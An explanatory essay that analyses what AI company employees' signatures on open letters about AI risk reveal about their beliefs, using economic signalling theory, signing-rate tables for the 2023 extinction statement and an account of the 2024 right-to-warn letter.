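# What AI company employees' signatures on AI risk letters show about their beliefs

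## How a signature can be evidence of belief

Since 2023, employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have signed a series of public letters about the dangers of those systems. In some letters they warn of human extinction, and in others they ask for a particular law, protection against retaliation, or the means to slow development. The signers work on the technology themselves, but the lists of names are not an opinion poll of the industry, because they don't come from a sample of employees and don't count those who disagree.

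The usual name for the companies is frontier labs, meaning those that develop the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, also belong to the group. The main letters that their employees have signed, or could have signed, are these:

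- 22 March 2023: the "pause letter" of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asking for a six-month halt to the training of the largest models.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on the risk of extinction.
- November 2023: a letter in which most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, resigned.
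- 4 June 2024: *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by current and former employees who wanted freedom to criticise AI companies in public.
- 9 September 2024: a statement by current and former employees backing SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, which Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported.
- October 2025: the Statement on Superintelligence, also from the Future of Life Institute, asking for a ban on building AI that far outstrips people.
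- February 2026: "We Will Not Be Divided", in which staff took Anthropic's side in a dispute with the Pentagon, the subject of Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.
- 28 July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development if that becomes necessary.

Lab employees are worth listening to on this subject because they know things that outsiders do not. *A Right to Warn* says that AI companies have a good deal of unpublished information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. But these employees are also paid by the companies they comment on, often partly in shares, and readers of the letters disagree about what the signatures show. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the July 2026 statement as unmistakable proof that many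 lab employees expect automated AI research (AI systems designing and training their successors) to speed up soon, and that the prospect terrifies them. He also noted that some critics dismiss such efforts as driven by profit or delusion.

### A statement that is also an act

Economists have long preferred to judge what people want by what they do. Paul Samuelson applied this idea to the theory of consumer demand in 1938. An economist can't observe how much satisfaction a shopper gets from tea, but can infer that she prefers it if she buys it when coffee costs the same. Her revealed preference is what her choices, rather than her answers to questions, show about what she wants or believes. Answers and choices can differ, so researchers interested in the difference measure both. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) did this in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, a study of how the public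 and policy-makers feel about testing policies by randomised trial.

Signing a petition is somewhat like making a choice, and experimenters use it that way because people in a survey may give the answer they think the researcher wants. *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, a review by Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, lists anonymous online petitions among the remedies, along with donations of real money and records of what people do outside the experiment, such as how they vote or what they spend. The petitions reduce the pressure to please the researcher because they are anonymous. The letters signed by AI company employees mostly print the signers' names, so they mostly lack that protection.

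People sign a letter partly because they agree with it and partly because of what they expect it to do. A researcher who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely may still sign because she wants regulators to pay attention. Her colleague may refuse, even though he thinks catastrophe is likely, because he expects the letter to achieve nothing or to backfire. An observer therefore needs to know what each of them was trying to achieve before inferring their beliefs from whether they signed.

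For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at MIT, emailed 143 early signers of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read it all. The respondents wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and one hoped the letter would give companies some cover for being cautious. They all agreed that AI development was moving too fast.

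So a signature on the pause letter was good evidence that someone was uneasy about the speed of AI development, but poor evidence that they supported the pause it demanded, let alone agreed with its darker passages. The sample was small, self-selected and weighted towards MIT, and the proportions may well be different among lab employees. Still, some lab employees probably also signed without agreeing with every line.

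Drafters know about this gap and word their letters to allow for it. Mowshowitz praised the wording of *Pacing the Frontier* because people could sign it without endorsing any particular view of the risks, so long as they thought it sensible to prepare. Such wording helps collect signatures, but it also means that readers can safely attribute to all the signers only the mildest belief the text allows.

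### What signing costs

Typing a name into a web form takes a few seconds. If signing had no other consequences, a signature would be what economists call cheap talk, a message the sender loses nothing by sending. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a listener can still learn from cheap talk to the extent that speaker and listener want the same thing, and that the messages become vaguer as their interests diverge. By that reasoning, a signature is more believable from an employee who simply wants the public to be accurately informed than from one who wants a rival regulated or his own company to look responsible.

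A costly signal, by contrast, is informative because someone who did not hold the belief it expresses would lose a lot by sending it. The standard example comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). If able people find it easier to get a degree than less able people do, an employer can infer ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

In Spence's model, a degree is evidence of ability because less able workers find it harder to earn. Signing a letter against one's employer is equally risky for sincere and insincere signers, because the employer can't tell them apart, but the sincere ones have more to gain. A worried employee gets to say something she thinks is important and perhaps makes it more likely that someone acts, while an unworried employee would risk her career for nothing. Few unworried employees will therefore sign, which makes a signature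 stronger evidence that the signer is worried.

The risk of signing varies enormously from one letter to the next. *A Right to Warn* is a dissenting letter, meaning that it contradicts the signer's company or criticises its conduct. Its signers wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", and they asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, which forbid current or former employees to criticise the company. *Pacing the Frontier* is an employer-endorsed letter, at least for staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both publicly supported it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it himself, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss.

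She may still be sincere, and people other than employers can also make signing unpleasant. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who expected the signature to annoy followers who want AI to develop faster. But management's approval removes the biggest deterrent to signing, and with it much of the reason to think that only believers would sign.

### When public and private views differ

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view other than one's private one because of social or professional pressure. In his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he defines a person's private preference as what they "would express in the absence of social pressures" (quoted in Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification*). *Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran 1987) presents an earlier model in which people decide what to advocate by weighing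 what they privately want, the social pressure on them, and the satisfaction they take in their own integrity. They falsify their preferences when they gain more from doing so than they lose.

Employees can falsify their views in either direction. The familiar case is the worried employee who keeps quiet. But Kuran also concluded from his model that a policy few people favour in private may win strong support in public. At a company whose leaders talk constantly about the dangers of AI, an unworried engineer might find it easier to sign than to explain why he hasn't.

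Several experiments suggest how large the effect can be, and the most useful one for interpreting open letters took place in Lebanon. In *Why Are People Not Willing to Publicly Support Political Reform?*, Paler, Marshall and Atallah (2018) asked 2,496 people to sign a petition against the country's sectarian division of power, and randomly assigned whether signers' names would be public. 70% signed when they could stay anonymous, compared with 50% when their names would be public. The researchers attributed the drop largely to fear of punishment by political leaders who control benefits and by people's own families and communities.

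The breakdown by group matters as much as the total. More than 80% of both Sunnis and Shias signed the anonymous version. Making names public cut support by 29 percentage points among Sunnis and by 18 among Shias. Anyone who saw only the public signatures would have concluded that Shias were considerably keener on reform, when much of the difference lay in how exposed each group felt. Two AI companies could differ in the same way. (The comparison is loose, of course: sectarian patronage in Lebanon is a harsher thing than an awkward conversation with a manager in San Francisco, though the loss of valuable shares is not nothing.)

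People under this sort of pressure often say nothing, which is easier than lying. For *Threshold Disclosure* (2026), Bursztyn and Fasnacht held votes at the University of California, Berkeley on whether transgender women should take part in women's sports. Public voting nearly doubled the rate of abstention and reduced support for the stigmatised option. An open letter offers no way to vote against it, so a missing signature could mean that someone disagreed, was afraid to sign or was on holiday. *Justifying Dissent* (2023) makes the general point that dissent is often scarce because people are afraid to speak, not because few of them disagree.

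Whether someone signs also depends on what other people do. In a 1963 laboratory study, *Racial Attitudes and the Action of Negro- and White-Background Figures*, each participant watched a researchers' assistant, posing as another student, sign or refuse to sign a petition before being asked to sign it themselves. Some of the assistants were Black, and the researchers had expected that participants' racial attitudes might matter, but these did not appear to play a strong role. On the whole, the situation influenced participants more than their personal characteristics did. If that holds for engineers, some will sign a letter that opens with the names of three chief scientists but would not have signed the same text without those names.

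It also means that a signature count can jump without anyone changing their mind. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the idea to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, and many of them may come into the open at once when the opposition appears slightly larger. Duffy and Lafky (2018), in *Living a Lie*, tested a related model in the laboratory. They found that people can keep publicly conforming to an old opinion after a new one has become the majority view, because the members of the new majority do not know about each other.

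The preface to the Center for AI Safety's statement says that voicing concern about the most severe risks can be difficult, and that the statement is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts share that concern. *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (Reece, 2026) quotes a similar argument from the February 2026 letter about pressure on the companies, that the strategy of dividing them "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If the letters' organisers are right, silence before a letter was poor evidence of indifference, and silence after it is slightly better evidence, but only among people who felt free to sign.

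### From a count to a share

A simple model keeps these considerations apart. The signing rate is the number of a company's staff who signed a letter, divided by its headcount at the time. (Former employees, who signed both of the 2024 letters, do not belong in it.) Three things determine the rate:

signing rate = reach × share who agree × share of those who will sign

Reach is the share of staff whom the organisers asked to sign, or who knew of the letter while it was open. The second term is the share of those people who agree with the text. The third, willingness, is the share who sign among those who know of the letter and agree with it. Fear, indifference, a dislike of open letters and a backlog of email all lower willingness.

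If everyone who signs is sincere, the signing rate is a lower bound on the share of staff who agree, because none of the three terms can exceed 1. The rate will usually be a good deal lower than that share, but how much lower depends on two numbers that the list of signatures does not contain.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 50 of them (5%) sign a letter. If reach was 0.5 and willingness 0.2, then 500 employees knew about the letter and a fifth of those who agreed with it signed, so 250 of the 500 agreed, or 50%. If reach was 1 and willingness 0.5, then all 1,000 knew about it and half of those who agreed signed, so 100 agreed, or 10%. The same 50 signatures could therefore come from a company where half the employees agree with the letter or from one where only a tenth do.

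The 50% in the first case describes only the 500 people the letter reached. Applying it to the whole company assumes that the other 500 agree at the same rate, which may be badly wrong because letters tend to spread among friends and through particular teams. The figure for the company could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the other 500 agree, to 75%, if all of them do.

Some signers may also be insincere. If people who disagree with a letter sign it anyway, the signing rate is no longer a reliable lower bound on the share of employees who agree with it. For example, in a company of 1,000 where everyone had heard of the letter and nobody agreed with it, there would still be 50 signatures if one employee in twenty signed to keep in step with management. Nothing suggests that any lab resembles this extreme case, but it shows why the employer's attitude matters even when we are only counting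 signatures.

### What a single name is worth

The same reasoning applies to one person. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that an employee is seriously worried about AI. How far her signature should move that estimate depends on how much more likely a worried employee is to sign than an unworried one.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI company employees, 300 are worried about AI risk. If 20% of the worried employees and 1% of the others would sign a dissenting letter, it would have 60 worried signers and 7 others. A signature would therefore raise the probability that an employee is worried from 30% to about 90% (60 out of 67).

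If the employer's approval of the letter raised the share of unworried employees who signed to 10%, there would be 70 unworried signers alongside the same 60 worried ones, and a signature would raise the estimate only to about 46%. The list would nearly double, from 67 names to 130, but each name would lose most of its value as evidence. A milder text would have a similar effect, because it also gives unworried people less reason to hold back.

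In practice, an employer's approval would probably lead more worried employees to sign as well. If 60% of 300 worried employees and 10% of 700 unworried employees signed, 180 of the 250 signers would be worried, so a signature would raise the estimated chance that an employee is worried from 30% to 72%.

The same arithmetic applies to missing names. With the dissenting letter, 240 worried and 693 unworried employees do not sign, so a missing name lowers the estimated chance that an employee is worried only from 30% to about 26%. The change is small because most worried employees would not sign anyway. With the approved letter, which 60% of worried employees sign, a missing name lowers the estimate to 16%. A missing name is stronger evidence that someone is not worried when signing is easy and everyone has heard of the letter.

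## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The New York Times reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). They included the chief executives of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

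Hardly anyone from those companies had signed the pause letter ten weeks earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but its prominent signatories include only three people from DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three were the researchers Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, and Krakovna had co-founded the institute. The Decoder, a technology news site, also found a Google developer among the first 1,125 names, and no one from OpenAI. A longer early copy, reposted as *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), adds a design manager from Meta's responsible AI team. Other lab employees may well be among the thousands of less prominent signatories, but none of the labs' leaders signed.

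The text of the pause letter largely explains this. It called for a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. It also quoted OpenAI's own remark that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come. An OpenAI engineer who signed would have been publicly telling her employer to halt its main project. Ten weeks later, at least 15 OpenAI employees signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction. They are unlikely to have all become worried in between, so they had probably been worried in March too, but had disagreed with the pause or thought it unwise to ask for one.

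### A sentence without a demand

CAIS kept the statement short on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks and remedies but shared a general concern. He said a list of 30 proposed interventions would have diluted the message. He described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private, and he thought that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". CAIS's stated aim of creating common knowledge was meant to correct that belief.

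Signers did not have to give a probability, a date or an account of how AI might kill everyone. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 20% within a decade and one who puts it at 0.5% within a century could both sign sincerely, because even a 0.5% chance is worth a great deal of effort to prevent. Signers also did not have to decide whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war, because the statement uses the word "alongside" and does not rank the two.

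A sincere signature on the CAIS statement shows that someone thinks the risk is more than negligible, but not how worried they are. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the best known of those who thought it was negligible. In 2024 he called concerns about existential risk "complete B.S.", according to a survey of company statements by the Future of Life Institute.

The statement also doesn't say who should mitigate the risk. A "global priority" might mean treaties, more safety research or a halt to development, and a chief executive could sign without changing anything at his company. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a specific measure, a ban on building superintelligence, and Futurism pointed out that neither Altman nor Amodei signed.

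### Signatures by employer

The names, at least, are reliable, because the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) confirmed each signer by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). CAIS kept the statement open to new signatures after the launch. The fullest copy of the list dates from October 2024 and breaks off at a "Show More" button, so any count from it is a minimum.

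The table below counts signatories by employer. People with joint posts at a university and a lab count towards the lab. Retired staff and board members are left out, including Adam D'Angelo, who sat on OpenAI's board and ran the website Quora. People who signed after the launch are included under the employer the list gives. CAIS seems not to have updated most of the employers listed, so headcounts from 2023 are the right ones to divide by, at least roughly. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI in May 2024 but were still listed under it in October.

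| Employer | Signers, October 2024 copy | Of these, joint posts | Signers, 31 May 2023 copy | Staff in 2023 | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 2 | 10 | 160 | 9.4% |
| OpenAI | 29 | 0 | 15 | about 500 | 5.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 64 | 3 | 33 | about 2,500 | 2.6% |
| Rest of Google | 21 | 0 | 5 | – | – |
| Microsoft | 7 | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| Meta | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

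Google, Microsoft and Meta employ tens of thousands of people who have nothing to do with AI research, so calculating the share of all their employees who signed would be pointless. The two xAI signers co-founded the company, which Musk announced in July 2023, after the statement came out. One of the seven Microsoft signers works for Nuance, a subsidiary.

An earlier copy of the Center for AI Safety's page, archived the day after the launch, lists 58 people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All of them appear in the later copy, along with 50 more from these labs. Both copies break off at the same button, so some of those 50 may have signed at the start but been hidden in the earlier copy. But if most of them signed later, nearly half the signers from these three labs joined a list that their chief executives already headed.

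The number of employees at each company is less certain than the number who signed. Roose (2023), who spent several weeks reporting inside Anthropic, gave its headcount as 160 in July 2023 in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*. Steven Levy's Wired profile that September, *What Does OpenAI Really Want*, put OpenAI's at about 500. Both companies were growing very fast, and The Information reported that Anthropic went from 85 employees at the start of the year to 300 near its end, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. The signing rates would be about 18% for Anthropic and 8% for OpenAI using the earliest figures, and 5% and 4% using the latest, so Anthropic's rate is higher either way.

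The figure for Google DeepMind comes from The Information's *Google DeepMind* (2025), which put the lab's headcount at 5,600 in March 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Taken literally, "two years earlier" means March 2023, a month before Google announced that it was merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind (Google DeepMind, 2023). If the 2,500 excludes Brain staff, the true signing rate was below 2.6%.

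To match Anthropic's rate, OpenAI would need 18 more signers among the names hidden behind the button, which is possible, and Google DeepMind would need about 170 more. Google DeepMind had the most signers of any lab but the lowest rate of the three, so ranking the labs by number of signers would reverse the order.

### Which employees signed

Grouped roughly by job title, the 108 signers from the three labs included 16 executives or co-founders, 83 people in research or engineering, seven in policy or governance, and two in product management or sales.

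Executives account for much of the difference in signing rates between Anthropic and OpenAI. Six of Anthropic's 15 signers were co-founders, including Amodei, his sister Daniela (the company's president) and Jared Kaplan (the chief scientist). OpenAI also had six senior signers, including Altman, Sutskever (then chief scientist) and Mira Murati (then chief technology officer). Google DeepMind had four. Without these people, the signing rates are about 5.8% at Anthropic, 4.7% at OpenAI and 2.4% at Google DeepMind. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to about one, and a handful of hidden names could close it. The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic was a small company with many worried founders, but weak evidence that its ordinary employees were more worried than OpenAI's in 2023.

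Safety researchers were prominent among the technical signers. Leike led OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making AI systems do what people intend, and Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving led similar teams at Google DeepMind. Their signatures are the least surprising on the list, because people who choose careers in preventing AI disasters presumably think such disasters are possible, and a public statement that the risk is important helps their field.

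The signatures of people who make the systems more capable are more telling, because acknowledging that the technology could be lethal reflects awkwardly on their own work. These signers include Nicholas Joseph, who led pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) at Anthropic, and Mark Chen, who was OpenAI's head of frontiers research. David Silver of Google DeepMind, who also signed, was one of the scientists behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at Go. The Center for AI Safety credited Sutskever, another signer, with a part in every version of GPT.

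It is hard to tell how many signers belong to each camp because their job titles rarely show it. Of OpenAI's 18 non-executive technical signers, 14 are listed as "Member of Technical Staff", a title the company uses on both safety and product teams. Most of Google DeepMind's are listed simply as research scientists or engineers.

The policy staff who signed came from only two labs, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's four included Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, and Daniel Kokotajlo. Google DeepMind's three included Allan Dafoe, who led its work on strategy and governance. Nobody with a policy title signed from Anthropic, although Jack Clark, a co-founder who ran its policy work, was briefing members of Congress about AI risk at the time. Ben Mann, another co-founder, is also missing from the visible list. He told Roose that he was "actually not too concerned" and struck him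 as the least worried person he met there. Inferring a lack of concern from a missing signature would therefore be wrong in Clark's case, though right in Mann's.

### When the boss signs first

All three chief executives signed the statement, so it was employer-endorsed at all three labs, and employees who agreed with it had nothing obvious to fear from management. Roose reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, said he had left Google that same month to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. Dozens of people who stayed at Google signed the same statement as he did. Google employees could evidently endorse this one sentence safely, though Hinton wanted to say more about the dangers than it did.

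Employees who weren't worried had a mild reason to sign anyway, and perhaps a few did. But managers probably didn't press their staff much to sign. If they had, far more than 6% of OpenAI's employees and 9% of Anthropic's would probably have done so.

If signing was safe and the text so mild, it is unclear why nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign. What Roose found there that summer suggests that a lack of worry does not fully explain it. Dread was "a dominant theme" of his conversations. One employee told him that worry about AI often kept him awake, and another put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within ten years at 20%. Roose was a guest of the company and did no survey, and he met some calmer people besides Mann. Still, his account suggests that well over 9% of the staff could have signed in good conscience.

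Part of the explanation is probably that many employees never had a reason to think about signing. CAIS first showed the text to a few well-known experts, and it then reached several of the labs, apparently through personal contacts. No lab is known to have circulated it to all staff. The presentation may have discouraged other employees. CAIS said it wanted to show the concern of "experts and public figures", and its list sorts nearly everyone into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". A recruiter or junior engineer who fully agreed with the statement might not have felt that either heading applied to them.

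Meta's leadership was hostile to the statement's message. TIME noted at the launch that no Meta employees were on the list and that LeCun had already dismissed such warnings. The two who signed later were a research scientist in Meta's AI division and a director of marketing science. They went against the public position of LeCun, their company's most famous scientist, so their signatures are probably stronger evidence of conviction than those of Anthropic employees. For the same reason, it is harder to tell what Meta employees who didn't sign believed.

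### Was it marketing?

Many people first suspected that the companies had something to gain. Roose described the suspicion that AI labs were stoking fear out of self-interest, and that the talk of destruction was a backdoor way of advertising because it made their products sound impressive. In 2025, The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that some in the field still saw such warnings as exaggerated or even strategic.

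This view has some merit. According to Roose, Anthropic's reputation for caution had improved its image and given its executives more influence with regulators and lawmakers. In the same year, a leaked document showed that the company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion for a model it expected to be ten times as capable as the best existing ones. Signing a statement that contained no demands was consistent with both that reputation and those plans, and it didn't require the company to give anything up.

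But some of the signers had also acted on their worries when it was expensive to do so. Anthropic built a version of Claude in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it from the public because employees feared misuse. ChatGPT then became the product that everyone had heard of. A company interested only in attention would have released Claude. (The account comes from Anthropic, and a young company may have had other reasons to delay, but the lost head start was real.)

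Some of the warnings also predate the products. The Future of Life Institute quotes Altman saying in 2015, before OpenAI had a chatbot to advertise, that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". He therefore didn't invent the worry in 2023 to sell ChatGPT, although it was of some use to him even in 2015, because he was about to co-found a laboratory that presented itself as the safe alternative.

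A more specific version of the charge is that the statement prepared the public to accept rules that would protect the incumbents. Two weeks before it appeared, Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should intervene, and he supported requiring developers of the most powerful models to get a licence. Large companies can afford the lawyers and safety tests that a licence would require, but small competitors may not be able to.

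Altman's later conduct gives the critics some support. TIME noted in its report on the statement that he had called for global regulation while resisting the European Union's actual proposals. According to the Future of Life Institute, by 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Perhaps he had only ever wanted rules on his own terms, or perhaps he had become less afraid, since by then he was also writing that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". His 2023 signature is consistent with both explanations, and in either case it is not a good guide to what he believes now.

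The objection is much weaker for the other signers. The statement does not mention licences or any other rule. An OpenAI researcher with shares in the company would gain if regulation kept competitors out, but adding her name to several hundred others could hardly affect whether that happened, so her shares gave her almost no reason to sign. She might still have signed out of self-interest if she thought that Altman would notice and approve. The hundreds of professors who signed had no such employer to please, so the charge of corporate marketing hardly applies to them.

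Meta's behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. If frightening people sold AI products, Meta's leaders had as much reason to do it as anyone, but they did the opposite, which counts against the marketing theory. But Meta was releasing its models for others to download and modify, and strict rules on powerful models would have hurt that strategy, so its leaders' scepticism was as convenient for them as Altman's worry was for him.

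Critics of the March letter had also complained that talk of an apocalypse distracted people from the harm that AI companies were already doing, which would suit the companies. Hendrycks answered that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were important too, and that societies could deal with several risks at once. He thought it would be equally reckless to ignore present harms or to look only at them. His reply defends the statement's content well enough, but it doesn't address why a company might prefer to discuss one kind of risk over the other. Anyone who suspects such a preference still has to explain why researchers with no say in their company's public relations signed.

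### Why did they keep building it?

The harder objection is that the signers went back to work building AI, which they would not have done if they really thought it might kill everyone. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, did not accuse anyone of lying, but he told Roose that for a developer who believes that language models carry existential risk, "the only responsible thing to do is to stop building more advanced language models". By the logic of revealed preference, the signers' beliefs should be judged by their jobs rather than their signatures.

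Amodei gave Roose three replies. First, he said that researchers need powerful models to study the dangers such models pose, and that a company that never releases anything leaves the public using products from less careful ones. Anthropic's founders had considered doing safety research on other companies' systems and decided against it. Second, he said that the discoveries that make models more dangerous often help to make them safer. Anthropic trains Claude partly by using a second AI model to check its answers against a written list of principles, which works only if the models are good enough at language to detect a violation. Third, he asked Roose to imagine that everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, leaving the work to people who did not care.

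Roose found the last argument the least convincing. It reminded him of the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with one, and it depends on Anthropic's motives staying the same under the pressure of the race. All three replies are weakened by supporting exactly what an ambitious AI company would want to do anyway, since people are good at finding reasons to do what they profit from. The replies are still coherent, and they show the flaw in using the objection as a test of belief.

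An employee might think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if only careless companies build advanced AI, and a 9% chance if her own company builds it too. By her own estimates she should stay, even though a 9% chance of catastrophe is appalling. A colleague who thinks the company's participation speeds up the race and raises the risk from 10% to 11% should leave. The two agree almost exactly about how dangerous AI is, and either could sign the CAIS statement. She may stay because she thinks her company does more good than harm, because she likes the work and the salary, or because someone equally capable would soon replace her, so her decision does not show that she thinks the danger is imaginary.

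Continuing to build AI is evidence against only an extreme version of the belief. Someone who was nearly certain that the next model would kill everyone, and that resigning could help prevent it, would have no good reason to stay. Signing the statement didn't require that belief, and even the Anthropic employee who put the chance of disaster at 20% thought it was much more likely to be avoided. Roose found that many people at the company worried obsessively about controlling AI but also thought the problem could be solved.

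The argument about staying applies more strongly to who was there to sign. When Levy asked OpenAI's executives whether someone who didn't expect human-level AI could work there comfortably, most thought not. People who expect little from AI are therefore scarce at the labs, and they are also the least likely to fear it. Those who agree with Liang that building it is indefensible are scarce too, because they turn down the job or leave. That leaves plenty of employees who take the danger seriously and believe they are helping, and the CAIS statement was easiest for them to sign. Kaplan gave Roose a different explanation, that many colleagues had arrived sceptical of the long-term dangers and changed their minds when they saw how fast the models were improving. If he is right, their concern deserves more weight, because it came from seeing something outsiders could not. A list of signatures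 can't show how many signers changed their minds after joining and how many had been worried all along.

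## The 2024 right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, a year after the extinction statement, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The chief executives of both companies had signed the extinction statement, but neither company backed this letter. Its signers did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

The signers described risks including deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and a loss of control over autonomous AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". They pointed out that AI companies had acknowledged the same risks. The signers dissented by arguing that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that unusual corporate structures (such as OpenAI's non-profit board) are not enough to change that. The companies had only weak duties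 to tell governments what they knew about the dangers, and no duty to tell the public. That left employees to inform the public, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Whistleblower laws offered little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism through a person's vested equity (shares they have already earned);
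- to provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can talk publicly about risks as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Signing meant accepting that the risks were real and that employees should be free to discuss them. It did not mean believing that a catastrophe was likely, and the signers seem to have differed on that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, according to Kevin Roose's New York Times report, which the NZ Herald reprinted. His co-organiser Daniel Ziegler told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday carried, that the group also cared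 about fairness, misuse and lost jobs, and that he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in making all the companies more open. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed because he thought the technology could pose an existential threat and that any lab building it had to earn the public's trust.

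### Who the 13 were

The letter gives each signer's company and whether they still worked there. Six of the 13 appear only as "Anonymous".

| Company | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 13 |

The five named former OpenAI employees were Kokotajlo, Ziegler, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. Ramana Kumar, who had signed the pause letter while at DeepMind, had since left the company.

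Several news outlets misreported who signed the letter. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* described all 13 signatories as former OpenAI employees, but only seven were. Roose wrote that the group included nine current and former OpenAI employees, but the letter lists 11. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* gave the correct total but left Wainwright out of its list of names. TIME and the Associated Press reported the right numbers.

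The most misleading mistake in coverage of the letter was to list Anthropic among the signers' companies. Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, in the Washington Post, and SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) both did this. Anthropic's only connection to the letter is that Nanda, one of the signers, had worked there before joining Google DeepMind. No current Anthropic employee signed, so the letter is not evidence of dissent inside that company.

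### Equity and exit agreements

Until a few weeks before the letter, people who left OpenAI and then criticised it risked losing vested equity that could be worth millions of dollars. According to the chronology in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that forbade them even to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, risked losing their equity.

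Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. In an online comment on 11 May 2024, he said he expected to lose about $1.7 million in equity, roughly 85% of his family's net worth. Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved that provision. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also dropped the nondisparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

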